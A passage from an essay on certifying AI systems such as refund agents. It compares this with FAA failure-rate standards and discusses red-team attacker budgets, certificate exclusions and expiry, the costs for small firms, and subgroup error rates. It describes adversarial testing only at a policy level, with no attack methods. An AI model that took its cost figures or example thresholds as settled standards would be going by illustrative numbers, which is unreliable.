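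This reply works only where something outside the model can limit the harm. If a chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon, a spending cap won't limit the harm, so a regulator has to decide whether the measured resistance to attack is good enough. Sometimes it should issue no certificate. Even for harm this serious, demanding a perfect score would be too strict, because the FAA requires only that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable. A developer could also withhold the dangerous ability or offer it only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

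Giving the testers 200 hours rather than 100 or 2,000 is also hard to justify. Any exact figure is partly arbitrary, including aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Regulators started from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. They then divided the resulting 10⁻⁷ per hour among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures. The limit has still been useful because every manufacturer designs to it.

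The attacker budget can be based on the threat. For refund fraud, testers should keep trying until a thief with their skills would earn more from legitimate work. For weapons, the budget has to match the effort of people who don't care about profit, so it may have to be far larger. A certificate can also give the success rate at 20, 200 and 2,000 hours, so that readers can see whether extra effort still raises it. There is also good reason for the certificate to expire, because these measures don't cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

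Certificates can also create false confidence. A busy customer may see the word "certified" and never read that leaks of personal data are not covered. The people who sign can be overconfident too. Barrett and colleagues warn that safety documents can become detached from real understanding, because companies are in a hurry and AI can now write documents that look coherent. They propose that the decision-maker make a written claim to understand the case well enough to decide, and support it by explaining the case, reasoning about it, predicting from it, challenging it and revising it. The decision-maker must also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

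For the refund agent, an examiner might ask the shop's manager what would happen without the weekly cap. A manager who can't work out that the largest possible weekly loss would rise from £200,000 to £280,000 probably shouldn't sign. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for their own examples but haven't yet tried them on anyone, so their value is uncertain. The certificate should also put its exclusions and expiry date at the top, and should never combine its results into a single score.

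Small firms have a stronger complaint, because much of the cost of certification is fixed. At £150 an hour, the 200-hour attack costs £30,000. Checking 20,000 requests at two minutes each takes about 670 hours, or £13,300 at £20 an hour. Doing both twice a year costs about £87,000, which is 0.04% of sales for a firm with £200 million in sales and 4.3% for one with £2 million. A shop with 20 refund requests a day would also need nearly three years to collect 20,000 of them.

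Both laws reduce requirements for smaller firms. Illinois requires frameworks and audits only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU lets many small firms meet parts of the quality management requirements in a simplified way. But exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake if the harm doesn't depend on the firm's size, as with a model that gives advice about weapons.

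Scaling the evidence to the possible loss would be better. For a small shop with 20 requests a day, a cap of £1,000 would comfortably cover ordinary refunds. If the shop checked 600 requests and found no wrongful refunds, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.5% on its failure rate, or a loss of about £4 a day. A regulator could accept that and waive the red-team test, much as the FAA waives probability calculations for minor failures.

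Small firms could also share costs. If the developer of the underlying model published a safety case for it, thousands of firms could use that evidence instead of each testing the model separately. They would still have to test their whole service, including its filters and tools. Barrett and colleagues found that customers would benefit from such safety cases but that leading developers don't currently provide them.

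Finally, defenders of average rates can argue that most AI failures are frequent and mild, and that a certificate for those needs little more than an average. They are right about individual wrongful refunds, spelling mistakes, poor film recommendations and misfiled photographs. In the case of refunds, a red team would add little to the estimate of £60 a day, and a proof that the agent never makes a mistake would be impossible to obtain and of little use.

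Even for mild harms, the average should cover the right group. If the agent wrongly refuses 1% of valid requests overall but 20% of those from people who write poor English, the overall figure doesn't show how serious the problem is for those customers. The shop should measure their rate separately, as the FAA does with the risks of landing. Mild failures can also add up, and the FAA warns that several minor or major failures can together have hazardous or even catastrophic effects. A certifier who relies on an average should therefore first check that each failure will stay mild and that the failures won't combine to cause serious harm.
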